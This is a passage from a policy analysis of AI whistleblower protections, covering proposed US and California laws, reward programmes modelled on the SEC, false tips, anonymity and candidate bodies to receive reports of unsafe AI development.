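| Which dangers count? | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Ideally, dangers to public health and safety; at least SB 53's catastrophic risks, whatever the cause | Substantial and specific dangers |
| What must the worker believe? | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Good-faith belief |
| Who qualifies besides current employees? | Former employees and independent contractors | Also outside evaluators, board members, job applicants, helpers and close relatives | Contractors, subcontractors, unpaid advisers and outside testers |
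| Is disclosure to the press protected? | No | Not recommended | Official channels only |

The phrase "substantial and specific" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), which concerned a police chief who warned that her force was too small, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this standard suits AI better than SB 53's threshold because courts have never required a catastrophe.

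That is right about the size of the harm, but its likelihood and timing could still be disputed. Suppose a tester finds that a model due for release next month gives expert help with a pathogen. The harm would be enormous and could come soon, but only if someone with the will and the equipment uses the model. A company would call that speculative. The tester's best response is the test result, which is much more specific than a general fear about where AI is heading. Someone who believes that the next generation of models might escape human control, but has no test result to support this, would probably not qualify for protection.

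The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" raises a different problem. The Act doesn't define it, and no other federal whistleblower law contains it, according to Gitau and colleagues. They object that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence.

The first part of this objection is somewhat overstated. The Act protects a report of anything the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. If the company added a filter and she bypassed it in an afternoon, she could easily defend her belief as reasonable.

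The phrase weakens protection more at the start of a case. Suppose the tester gets the alarming result and tells her manager at once, and the manager fires her the same day. The company could argue that the Act did not protect her because she had reported a danger but not a failure to respond to it, since the company had only just heard. Most workers report internally first, as employers should want, and this reading would leave them exposed when they do. A court might well avoid such a result, but the worker would have to depend on the court to do so.

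The words have a reasonable purpose, since a company already dealing with a danger properly has less need of a government inquiry. If they were removed, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, the company could still explain its response to whoever received the report. The only change would be that the worker's job no longer depended on the quality of that response.

### Testers whom the developer doesn't pay

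Developers often let outside groups test a model before release, sometimes without paying them. Suppose a researcher at such a group learns that the developer told a regulator only about the tests its model had passed. The Act appears to prohibit the group from firing her for reporting this, because the group pays her salary. But the developer doesn't pay her, so it isn't her employer, and the Act would give her no claim if the developer barred her from its models or ended the partnership. A tester whom nobody pays would have no protection.

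Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also bar retaliation by any entity whose contract lets it influence that person's work. LawAI also wanted to protect outside testers, and praised an early draft of SB 53 that still covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

A narrow definition of who is covered can leave whistleblowers unprotected, as happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

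Even under an extended definition, the remedies of reinstatement and double back pay would mean little to someone the developer never employed. A court would have to rely on the Act's provision for "any other appropriate remedy". It might order the developer to restore the person's access, but judges may hesitate to force a company to share an unreleased model with a critic.

When a safety researcher employed to find flaws reports one, the employer may claim that she was only doing her job, not blowing the whistle. Ganz and Koch would expressly protect such reports. The Act doesn't mention them, although its general wording seems broad enough to cover them.

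### Disclosure to the press

A worker who took her evidence to a newspaper would have no protection under the Act, however grave the danger and however many officials had ignored her. Experts who agree on nearly everything else differ on whether to change this, and Ganz and Koch have given two answers. Their guide notes that international best practice protects public disclosure of urgent dangers, but concludes that "we would not recommend it" because it has no precedent in the United States. The analysis they wrote with Gitau and Sayidali, also from July 2026, recommends protection in any of three situations:

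- the worker has already used an internal or external channel, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time;
- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- she reasonably believes that official channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The claim about precedent leaves out federal employees. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some overnight flights. The whistleblower law for federal employees protected his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it. American law already includes this idea, though extending it to private companies would be new.

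The first of the three situations could be very common. No federal agency has clear power over a model that is dangerous but legal, so an agency that received a report might truthfully reply that it could do nothing. The worker could then go to the press with full protection. Supporters may welcome that, since publicity could be the only pressure available. But it would surprise a legislator who expected public disclosure to be a rare last resort.

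The proposal excludes classified information from this protection. It does not exclude a private company's unclassified but hazardous technical details, such as a test transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious. A safer rule would protect workers who tell the public that the test happened and what the company did about it, but would protect sharing the transcript only with officials.

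### Objections to broader protection

LawAI found whistleblower laws less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. The public argument over AI legislation has mostly concerned regulation in general. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but he was referring to burdensome AI rules, not protection for workers.

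The Act punishes companies for retaliating against someone who reports a danger, not for responding badly to the report. This partly answers the objection that the duties are vague, because a company that can't know in advance which response a court will consider "appropriate" can still comply by leaving the reporter alone. The vagueness is still a problem when a company wants to dismiss someone for poor work soon after she has raised a concern. The company would need good records, especially under the proposed 90-day presumption. An employee who expected to lose her job could even file a report first to make dismissal harder.

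Companies also worry about trade secrets. LawAI responds that a law could protect only reports to a designated government office that can handle secrets securely. The Act is looser because any of the 535 voting members of Congress could receive a report, and their offices vary in how well they guard documents. But allowing only one recipient would be a serious risk for workers. Wirecard's critics, for example, would have fared badly if they could have reported only to BaFin.

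The Act covers only a "lawful act" and contains no immunity for disclosing trade secrets, while the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to suspected violations of law. If a tester gave officials an internal memo about a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that she had taken a trade secret unlawfully and so failed the "lawful act" requirement. Ganz and Koch would close this gap by adding immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures.

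Leaks of dangerous information raise a similar concern because they could harm the public. The Act limits this risk by not protecting disclosures to the press, but a report to an agency could still contain instructions for a weapon. Ganz and Koch ask that the bodies receiving reports have confidential systems and access to technical experts. The Act requires neither, and it creates no reporting process of its own, although LawAI advised including one in any federal bill.

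The hardest objection is that an employee who lost an argument over strategy could present it to a regulator as a safety report and become difficult to fire. Safety staff at AI companies argue constantly about how fast to release models and how much to spend on research. The law for federal employees addresses this by not protecting disagreement with a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes that it reveals wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger.

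The Act has no such sentence, but its danger standard should have much of the same effect. A researcher who complains that her company spends too little on safety is describing a strategy she dislikes, whereas one who reports that it will release a particular model on Friday despite a failed biology test is describing a danger, even if she also dislikes the strategy. Ganz and Koch would protect a report whatever its motive, and that seems right, because a resentful employee's test result is as useful as anyone else's. Protecting employees whose warnings are right also means that some companies will have to keep, or pay off, a difficult colleague whose warning was reasonable but wrong.

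### Why Congress has not passed the Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the companion bill in the House, according to MeriTalk. Grassley's office said in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill responds to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. It also announced that 22 groups had written in support to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee on health, education, labor and pensions has jurisdiction over the bill.

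In June 2026 Grassley tried to bypass the committee. He and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. It is unclear whether the final bill will include the amendment.

Legal 500 reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass the Act itself by unanimous consent before Congress left for recess. Unanimous consent is fast because the Senate takes no recorded vote, but any one senator can block the bill, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The Act was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt evidently failed. Legal 500 names no objector and gives no reason.

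The failure reveals little about how much opposition the Act faces, because we don't know who objected or why. A senator can block a bill to bargain for something else. When Senator Jon Husted sought unanimous consent for a bill on data centres and energy costs, Senator Martin Heinrich proposed that the Senate pass his own, stronger bill instead, and another senator objected to that one. The timing was also poor. Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that wider negotiations had stalled.

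A larger bill could overtake the Act. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues report that it contained whistleblower protections, though they consider Grassley's stronger. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that the sponsors later split the draft and put its rules for the most powerful models into the FRONTIER Act. He lists that bill's requirements for risk plans, incident reports and outside verification, but mentions no protection for workers.

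According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If it passed without whistleblower provisions, workers in California could lose the protections SB 53 gives them. In a coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) had already asked Congress for Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act in addition to state protections, "never instead of" them. Grassley's bill contains nothing that would override state law.

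The Act will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Grassley or someone else would then have to reintroduce it, and it would have to go through committee again. Workers would gain the protections even if the Act lapsed, provided the final version of the defence bill included the amendment.

Democrats will control the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so a new version would still need Republican support. Its sponsors could drop "failure to appropriately respond" from the text before introducing the bill, without having to win a vote on an amendment.

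## Do rewards, anonymity and staffing make reporting programmes work?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would compensate workers who suffer for reporting, but it would not pay anyone to report. Some American agencies do pay for reports. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025), a briefing note, mentions programmes outside finance, including ones for motor vehicle safety and wildlife trafficking. An AI regulator that copied them would need to know what persuades insiders to come forward and have enough staff to use their reports.

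In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) recommend that an AI whistleblowing programme pay rewards, forbid retaliation, accept anonymous tips, employ enough people to read them, and advise workers who are unsure whether to report.

### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic articles, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing, the recipients and the motives.

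The researchers marked a question unclear when they couldn't answer it from the sources, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the retaliation rate is 57–67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Reported first to someone outside it | 50% |
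| Reported last to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Harmed their career by reporting | 43–57% |
| Helped their career by reporting | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |

The same person can be outraged, resentful and hopeful of a reward. At least 43% of these people feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. The main difficulty in learning from them is that they reported anyway, so the group excludes anyone whom such concerns kept from reporting.

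Beri and Baker acknowledge that every report in the sample succeeded. The sample also includes nobody who kept quiet, so it can't show why some people report and others don't. Moral objections may have been just as common, at 87%, among colleagues who stayed silent. Beri and Baker did collect information on those colleagues, but it was too sparse to publish.

Selecting famous cases also skews the figures. Anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous, so the true share who seek anonymity is almost certainly above 13%. Cases involving retaliation attract more attention, so the 57–67% figure may be too high. The shift towards outside recipients may also be overstated, because the sample leaves out problems that were quietly fixed internally, as did AIWI's six technology cases. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, 15 out of 30 would be consistent with a true share anywhere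 from about a third to two thirds.

Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had filed lawsuits that could pay them a share of the money recovered. Even so, the whistleblowers' main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported stress-related health problems.

The 30 cases provide the least evidence about rewards. Only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low share with a financial motive doesn't show that money is unimportant. For evidence that rewards work, Beri and Baker rely on economic research and the SEC's record.

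### The SEC's reward programme

The SEC had no general power to pay for tips until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, according to *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2018). The agency now pays people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, and the awards come from a fund financed by wrongdoers' penalties.

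The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how it chooses the percentage. Important information, help to investigators and use of the company's own reporting channel can raise it. Unreasonable delay and involvement in the wrongdoing can lower it, and in 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. If the maximum award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and none of these negative factors applies, the SEC starts from a presumption of 30%.

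The SEC's whistleblower programme receives far more tips than it rewards. Two people submitted a large share of the tips, and Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, a law firm's commentary, counts their 2024 tips separately from everyone else's. The 2024 award figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
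|---|---|---|
| All tips | About 24,980 | About 27,000 |
| Tips from the two most prolific people | About 14,000 | About 12,000 |
| Tips from everyone else | About 11,000 | About 15,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awarded | Over $255 million | Over $60 million |

The SEC's whistleblower award payments fell by more than half in 2025, even excluding the roughly $98 million that two people shared in 2024. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in 2025. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* calculates that about 15.6% of award decisions went in the claimant's favour, down from 34.53%. The SEC may have become stricter, or it may have cleared a backlog of weak claims, since it reports using several tools to process claims faster.

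Beri and Baker cite a complaint in a 2023 law review article that only 30 to 50 people sift the tips. With that many staff, each employee would have had 500 to 830 tips in 2024, or two to three every working day. In 2025 each would have had 540 to 900, or 300 to 500 without those from the two prolific senders. These figures are rough because the SEC's latest report gives no staff count. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the enforcement staff as lean and notes that the SEC has disbanded some enforcement units.

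The ratio of 47 recipients to 24,980 tips, about one in 530, doesn't show how likely a tip is to earn a reward. The tips and awards in a single year mostly belong to different cases, because an investigation, a lawsuit and a claim for an award can take years. Payments also lag behind awards. In 2025 the SEC awarded just over $60 million but paid out $170 million, presumably much of it on older awards. One whistleblower won an award that year but received nothing at the time, because the SEC had not yet collected any money from the wrongdoer.

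Beri and Baker also credit the programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That is a large sum for a small office, but it doesn't show how many of the whistleblowers would have reported without a reward.

### What a reward would be worth to an AI worker

California's SB 53 offers no rewards. If the state added them at the SEC's rate of 10% to 30% of the penalty, a worker whose report led to the maximum penalty of $1 million would receive $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, so the reward would cover about 5% to 15% of a loss that size. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, the worker would receive nothing, because the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million.

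Raising the reward percentage would not solve this, because even the whole penalty would cover only half of the equity. Beri and Baker also explain that a reward must stay below the sanction, since otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the difference. To match $2 million in equity, the penalty would have to be about $6.7 million at a 30% reward, or $20 million at 10%.

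The result is very different under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million, and a 10% to 30% share of that would be $30 million to $90 million. This too is hypothetical, because the EU AI Office pays no rewards, but whistleblowers have received rewards of that size elsewhere. In 2012 the US Internal Revenue Service paid Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million for revealing how the Swiss bank UBS helped rich Americans evade tax. Givati recounts that the cheque arrived five weeks after Birkenfeld left prison, where he had served time for his part in the scheme.

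A worker also has to consider her chance of getting the reward. If she expects reporting to lose her $2 million whatever the outcome, a $90 million reward breaks even at a 2.2% chance of success and a $30 million reward at 6.7%. Few people would risk most of their savings at those odds, but a $300,000 reward wouldn't cover her loss even if it were guaranteed.

Givati built an economic model to find the smallest reward that would deter a company from breaking the law. The reward has to rise with the company's gain from the violation relative to the fine, with the whistleblower's personal losses, and with the chance that a true report will fail. He expects young employees at a start-up to need a larger reward than car workers close to retirement, because they have more of their careers to lose. Beri and Baker apply this to AI, where companies could gain enormously from cutting corners and whistleblowers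 give up unusually high pay. They suggest a larger share of the fines than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the fines themselves are large enough.

If rewards depend on fines, someone whose tip persuades a regulator to stop a dangerous AI release in time may get nothing, because without a breach there is no fine. There would also be no money to share if the AI Office settled a case through dialogue. The tester in LawAI's bioweapon example would earn nothing in California if the release was lawful. A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum for a useful warning, but its staff would then have to put a monetary value on an accident that never happened.

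### False tips

Rewards could also tempt people to make false reports, which Givati's model shows can weaken deterrence as well as harm innocent companies. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule, and the fine is $50 million. If guilty companies pay the fine 30% of the time and innocent ones 5%, breaking the rule raises the chance of paying by 25 percentage points and the expected fine by $12.5 million, so the company obeys. If false reports succeed more often and innocent companies pay 15% of the time, breaking the rule raises the expected fine by only $7.5 million, so the company does better by breaking it.

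Surprisingly, Givati finds that a larger reward can help here, because it brings in proportionately more true reports than false ones. But it also leads to more punishment of the innocent. He concludes that a reward is worthwhile only if

p × C < h

where p is the probability that a false report leads to a sanction, C is the social cost of that mistake, and h is the harm that the reward prevents. For a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, h is so large that a programme could tolerate quite a few mistakes. For a safety report that a company files a day late, it could tolerate very few.

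Beri and Baker answer the worry about lying by arguing that the number of false tips matters less than their chance of success. That is right about deterrence, but someone still has to read the false tips. An experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025) suggests how many there could be when lying carries no penalty.

In one experiment, 147 students in Hamburg played in changing groups of three. A "manager" could embezzle money from a third person, and an "employee" who saw the manager's choice could report the manager, truthfully or falsely. Every report led to an investigation, which cost the manager money, and a guilty manager also paid a fine. The manager could then take some of the employee's money or entrust money to the employee, which benefited both if the employee returned enough of it. "Immunity" stopped the manager from taking money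 from an employee who had reported. "Anonymity" hid the report until after the manager had decided whether to take or entrust money.

| | No protection | Anonymity | Immunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who would report real embezzlement | 72% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Employees who would report an innocent manager | 13% | 22% | 31% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 32% | 24% | 8% |
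| Managers who entrusted money to the employee | 30% | 34% | 26% | 17% |

With both protections, embezzlement nearly disappeared, but 54% of the employees were willing to accuse an innocent manager. A false report carried no penalty and protected their money, so this figure doesn't predict behaviour in a real programme, where a liar can face prosecution. Anonymity alone made no statistically significant difference to either kind of report.

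Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, got a less encouraging result from a similar experiment. Protection led to more reports of real misbehaviour, but detection and deterrence did not improve as their theory had predicted. An earlier version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), suggests a possible reason: fraudulent claims gave prosecutors less incentive to investigate. In Hamburg, by contrast, every report automatically triggered an investigation. Employees who each face hundreds of tips a year are in a position more like that of the prosecutors, so protection and rewards may achieve little unless their office also has enough investigators.

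Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) argue in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that lawmakers can control false reports without giving up rewards. In their model, larger rewards go with tougher penalties for knowingly lying. The standard of proof also matters, because if courts demand too much proof, nobody reports, and if they demand too little, everybody does, whether or not the company is guilty. In both cases the company has no reason to obey the law. They note that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several American programmes.

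Buccirossi and colleagues also find that rewards work only where courts are accurate enough. That condition is harder to meet in AI than in accounting, because an auditor can check whether a payment happened, but experts may disagree about what a biology test implies. Penalties for lying don't deter sincere mistakes. The legal scholar Amanda Rose, whom they quote, expects few fabrications but thinks a large bounty could lead people to see honest conduct as suspicious. An AI programme would need staff who can rerun a test or find someone who can.

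*Major Study Busts the Myth of the ‘Vengeful Whistleblower’* (Whistleblower Network News, 2021) reports that only 4% of the 700 German companies in a KPMG survey said they had received deliberately false or vengeful reports from employees. Those employees presumably had no prospect of a large reward, so the survey can't show how one would affect their honesty.

### Money and moral motives

If most whistleblowers act from conscience, a reward might put some of them off because it could make a moral act look like a sale, to them or to their colleagues. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence as conflicting but conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. They cite Wallmeier (2023) as a review of the experiments, but it is an earlier version of the paper on the Hamburg experiment, which tested protection, and it only briefly summarises other people's work on rewards.

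The two most relevant studies in that summary reached different results. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that rewards made people more willing to report and did not substantially displace their other motives. In a field experiment in an education system, Fiorin found that staff became less willing to report absent colleagues when they were paid for it and the colleague would face consequences. The results may differ because of whom people were reporting. An AI worker who exposes an executive's decision is less obviously betraying a friend than a teacher who reports a colleague, but a safety researcher who reports a flawed evaluation may well be reporting her own team.

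In 2014 two British regulators, the Bank of England and the FCA, told Parliament that there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. Buccirossi and colleagues reply that such evidence already existed, citing in particular a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. It found that rewards under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, were highly effective in getting employees to speak. The study is stronger evidence on the number of reports than against the moral objection to rewards. Even if payment attracts more informants than it puts off, those it puts off may include some of the most scrupulous.

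Large rewards could also harm a company's internal channel. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), internal reporting first rises as the outside reward grows, then falls to zero. An employee who warns her company early may prevent the offence, which spares her the ordeal of reporting it outside, but she forgoes the reward. She prefers this when the reward is modest, but if it is huge, she does better by waiting for the company to break the law. Managers might respond by telling staff less, according to a model described in Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*.

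Neither model is about AI, but this kind of secrecy would be harmful in AI development, because safety researchers can't study a dangerous capability if managers hide the test results from them. The SEC pays more to people who used their company's channel, which reduces the incentive to wait. Buccirossi and colleagues nevertheless advise against making internal reporting compulsory, because guilty managers could buy the employee's silence before the authorities heard anything.

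### What anonymity costs the investigator

Anonymity protects the worker but deprives the investigator of the person who understands the evidence. The SEC's 2025 awards show how much such a person can contribute. One group of whistleblowers, who shared about $12 million, met enforcement staff many times. Another whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas.

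Suppose an AI office receives an unsigned letter stating that a model failed a biology test in March and that the company released it anyway. The investigator needs to know which version the company tested, whether anyone repeated the test, and where the results are. If she can't write back, she has to ask the company, which alerts it to the leak and lets it choose what to show her. She also can't tell whether the writer ran the test or heard about it secondhand, or, if more letters arrive, whether they all come from the same person.

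A two-way inbox like the ECB's solves much of this, because the investigator can question the worker before the company knows anything. The worker can also warn her that a particular question would expose them, perhaps because only two people saw a file.

A lawyer can confirm that a client really works at the company, remove identifying details from documents, and help a frightened person give a clear account. The SEC lets people claim awards anonymously if a lawyer represents them, though it must learn who they are before it pays. If the employer guesses who made the report and fires the worker, the worker can use the lawyer's dated record to prove that the report was theirs, which is otherwise difficult for someone who took care to leave no trace.

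Rewards affect who can afford legal help. A lawyer may take an SEC case in return for a share of the award, and then has a reason to turn away weak claims before they reach the agency. The EU AI Office offers no award, so a worker who reports to it must pay a lawyer herself or find a nonprofit that will help.

A worker cannot stay anonymous if the case depends on their testimony, even if they reported through an anonymous inbox or a lawyer. Investigators can often avoid needing that testimony by using the tip to find documents that prove the claim, such as test logs or records of who approved a release.

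## Which body should receive reports of unsafe AI development?

California's attorney general, the SEC and members of Congress receive reports from AI workers largely because they already received them from workers in other industries. Legislators choosing a recipient from scratch would have at least seven candidates, none of which can yet do everything the role requires.

### Six tests for a recipient body

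A good recipient would pass six tests:

- **Independence:** it doesn't rely on the accused for money, access or political success, and it took no part in the decision that the worker is reporting.
- **Power to compel:** it can make a company hand over documents and answer questions, and ideally it can delay a release.
- **Technical skill:** its staff can read a model evaluation, or can quickly reach someone who can.
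- **Confidentiality:** it can hide the worker's name from the employer and can write back to a worker who stays anonymous.
- **Secure storage:** it can hold trade secrets, or a transcript that explains how to make a weapon, without leaking them.
- **Jurisdiction over lawful dangers:** it may investigate a dangerous decision that breaks no law.

Ganz and Koch also ask for independent fact-finders, clear deadlines and a chance for the worker to contribute to the investigation. They consider an agency with the power to act as important as protection for workers, although most of the bills focus on protection.

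The qualities that a receiving body needs can conflict. Most people who can judge a frontier model work for a developer, used to work for one, or need a developer's permission to see its models. A body that hires them gains expertise but may lose some independence. The power to punish can also discourage reports, because an engineer who helped make a mistake might admit it to a body that can't punish anyone but not to a prosecutor.

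The ratings below are rough judgements about American bodies as they stand, or about proposed bodies as their supporters describe them.

| Candidate | Independence from developers | Power to compel | Technical skill | Secrecy | Lawful dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Good | Strong where a law applies | Low, but New York is hiring | Good for names, unproven for weapons data | Little power |
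| Market regulator | Good | Strong within its mandate | Low on AI | Good for names, unproven for weapons data | Only if the company also misled someone |
| Legislative committee | Varies by member | Subpoenas | Low | Uneven | Any subject |
| Dedicated AI office | Depends on its design | If legislators grant it | High, if it can pay | Good, if it has the funds | If legislators grant it |
| Incident hub | Close to industry | None | Moderate | Good | Can record them |
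| AI safety institute | Needs developers' consent | None | High | Probably good | Can study them |
| Nonprofit adviser | Depends on its funders | None | High | Can't safely take trade secrets | Can advise on them |

### Hotlines and incident hubs

LawAI wants any federal AI whistleblower law to include a reporting process, which could be a hotline or a designated government office. Several transport safety laws already direct an agency to write rules for such a process. It would give workers an obvious place to go and make their reports more likely to reach people equipped to handle them. But a hotline's value depends on the office that answers it.

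*How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a single hotline for all 50 states, perhaps under the National Association of Attorneys General. This would let the 50 offices share a few technical experts. But Frazier designed the hotline for consumers and wants it to collect good and neutral experiences of AI products as well as complaints. A warning about a nerve agent test would arrive among thousands of comments on chatbots, so workers would need a separate, secure channel.

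*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that Congress create a hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where companies, researchers and the public could voluntarily report AI incidents, as well as hazards that have not yet caused harm. One of its models is aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the regulator so that people can report mistakes to a body that doesn't police them.

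A worker could tell the hub about a dangerous release that broke no law, and give her name only to its staff. The staff could follow up credible threats and inform other agencies, but NIST can't enforce anything. Croxton and colleagues count its "excellent industry relationships" as an advantage. These relationships help when a company wants to disclose its own accident, but a worker accusing that company would see them as a supervisor conflict.

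The hub could also expose workers who report their employers. To encourage reporting, Croxton and colleagues would consider giving contributors early or fuller access to the data, including redacted versions of one another's reports. A company that contributed could then read its own employee's redacted complaint and recognise the author, unless she had opted out of sharing.

### Existing authorities or a dedicated office

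Attorneys general are the strongest existing candidates in the United States. Both SB 53 and Ganz and Koch's guide name them as recipients, and they can take companies to court. But they have little power over dangerous conduct that is legal, and few staff who could judge a biology evaluation.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could address many of the risks that an incident reporting system uncovers, perhaps without new powers over AI, and that a review of their current powers would show where the gaps are. Relying on them would be quick, since bodies such as the SEC already have investigators, but each would judge a failed safety test only by its existing mandate.

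The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and Ganz and Koch's guide also include members of Congress among the recipients of reports. A congressional committee can hear about any danger, lawful or not, and only Congress can close a gap in federal jurisdiction by changing the law. But a committee is a poor recipient for hazardous details, because few congressional staff could assess them and a politician may gain more from holding a dramatic hearing than from getting the problem fixed quietly.

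Beri and Baker argue for a dedicated office, a centralised body for the whole industry that receives, processes and investigates tips and offers incentives such as rewards or protection. It could help to enforce domestic AI rules and export controls on AI chips, and an international version could help to expose countries that cheat on an AI agreement. The office could also use mandatory training to teach workers how to report.

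No existing body has that combination of focus and skill, so this is the best candidate in principle. But Beri and Baker designed it to uncover breaches of AI regulations, and few such regulations exist yet. Like an attorney general, it would have no authority over dangerous but lawful conduct unless legislators granted it. Beri and Baker also warn that companies might cite a generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist audits.

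Staffing would be difficult too. Croxton and colleagues estimate that their hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Ganz and Koch report median pay of about $557,000, including equity, for an Anthropic engineer. At that rate, the hub's entire budget would cover 18 to 45 people, with nothing left for computers or offices. A public office would pay much less per person and could hire more people, but it would be competing for staff with the companies it investigates. Its staff would often have former colleagues at those companies or hope to work there later.

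### Safety institutes and nonprofit advisers

Croxton and colleagues would put their hub in NIST, which also houses America's CAISI, so they come close to proposing a government safety institute as a recipient. Such an institute has the skill to assess reports but can't compel companies to cooperate. It may also have tested the same model, and if it missed the danger, a worker's report would also be a criticism of the institute's testing.

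A nonprofit can help at an earlier stage. AIWI, which Koch founded, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets workers anonymously question jointly selected independent experts without revealing confidential information. For example, a worker might ask how alarming a certain kind of result would be, without naming the model or the company.

Such an adviser can stop a worker from risking her job over a misunderstanding, or persuade her that a worry she had dismissed is serious. But the federal trade secret immunity covers only disclosures to officials and lawyers, so she can't safely show the adviser the test itself, and the advice will depend on how well she describes it. Beri and Baker would put advisers inside the government office. Those advisers could more easily see the evidence, but a worker who only wants advice might fear that asking for it would start an investigation.

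### Conflicts of interest particular to AI

Governments buy AI systems and want their own country's developers to succeed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. A federal official who upheld a worker's report against one of those companies would contradict the president, who may have appointed that official.

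Bank supervision has a similar conflict of interest, because governments want their banks to prosper. But supervisors seldom need a bank's products to do their own work. An agency that has built its daily operations around an AI model would have to replace it if the agency accepted that the model was unsafe.

Outside testers also depend on developers for access. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the group tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment summarising one of the report's footnotes, companies could leave the exercise silently, and METR held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for describing these limits. But a whistleblower's claim is nearly always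 unflattering, so she needs a recipient that can repeat it without risking access it depends on.

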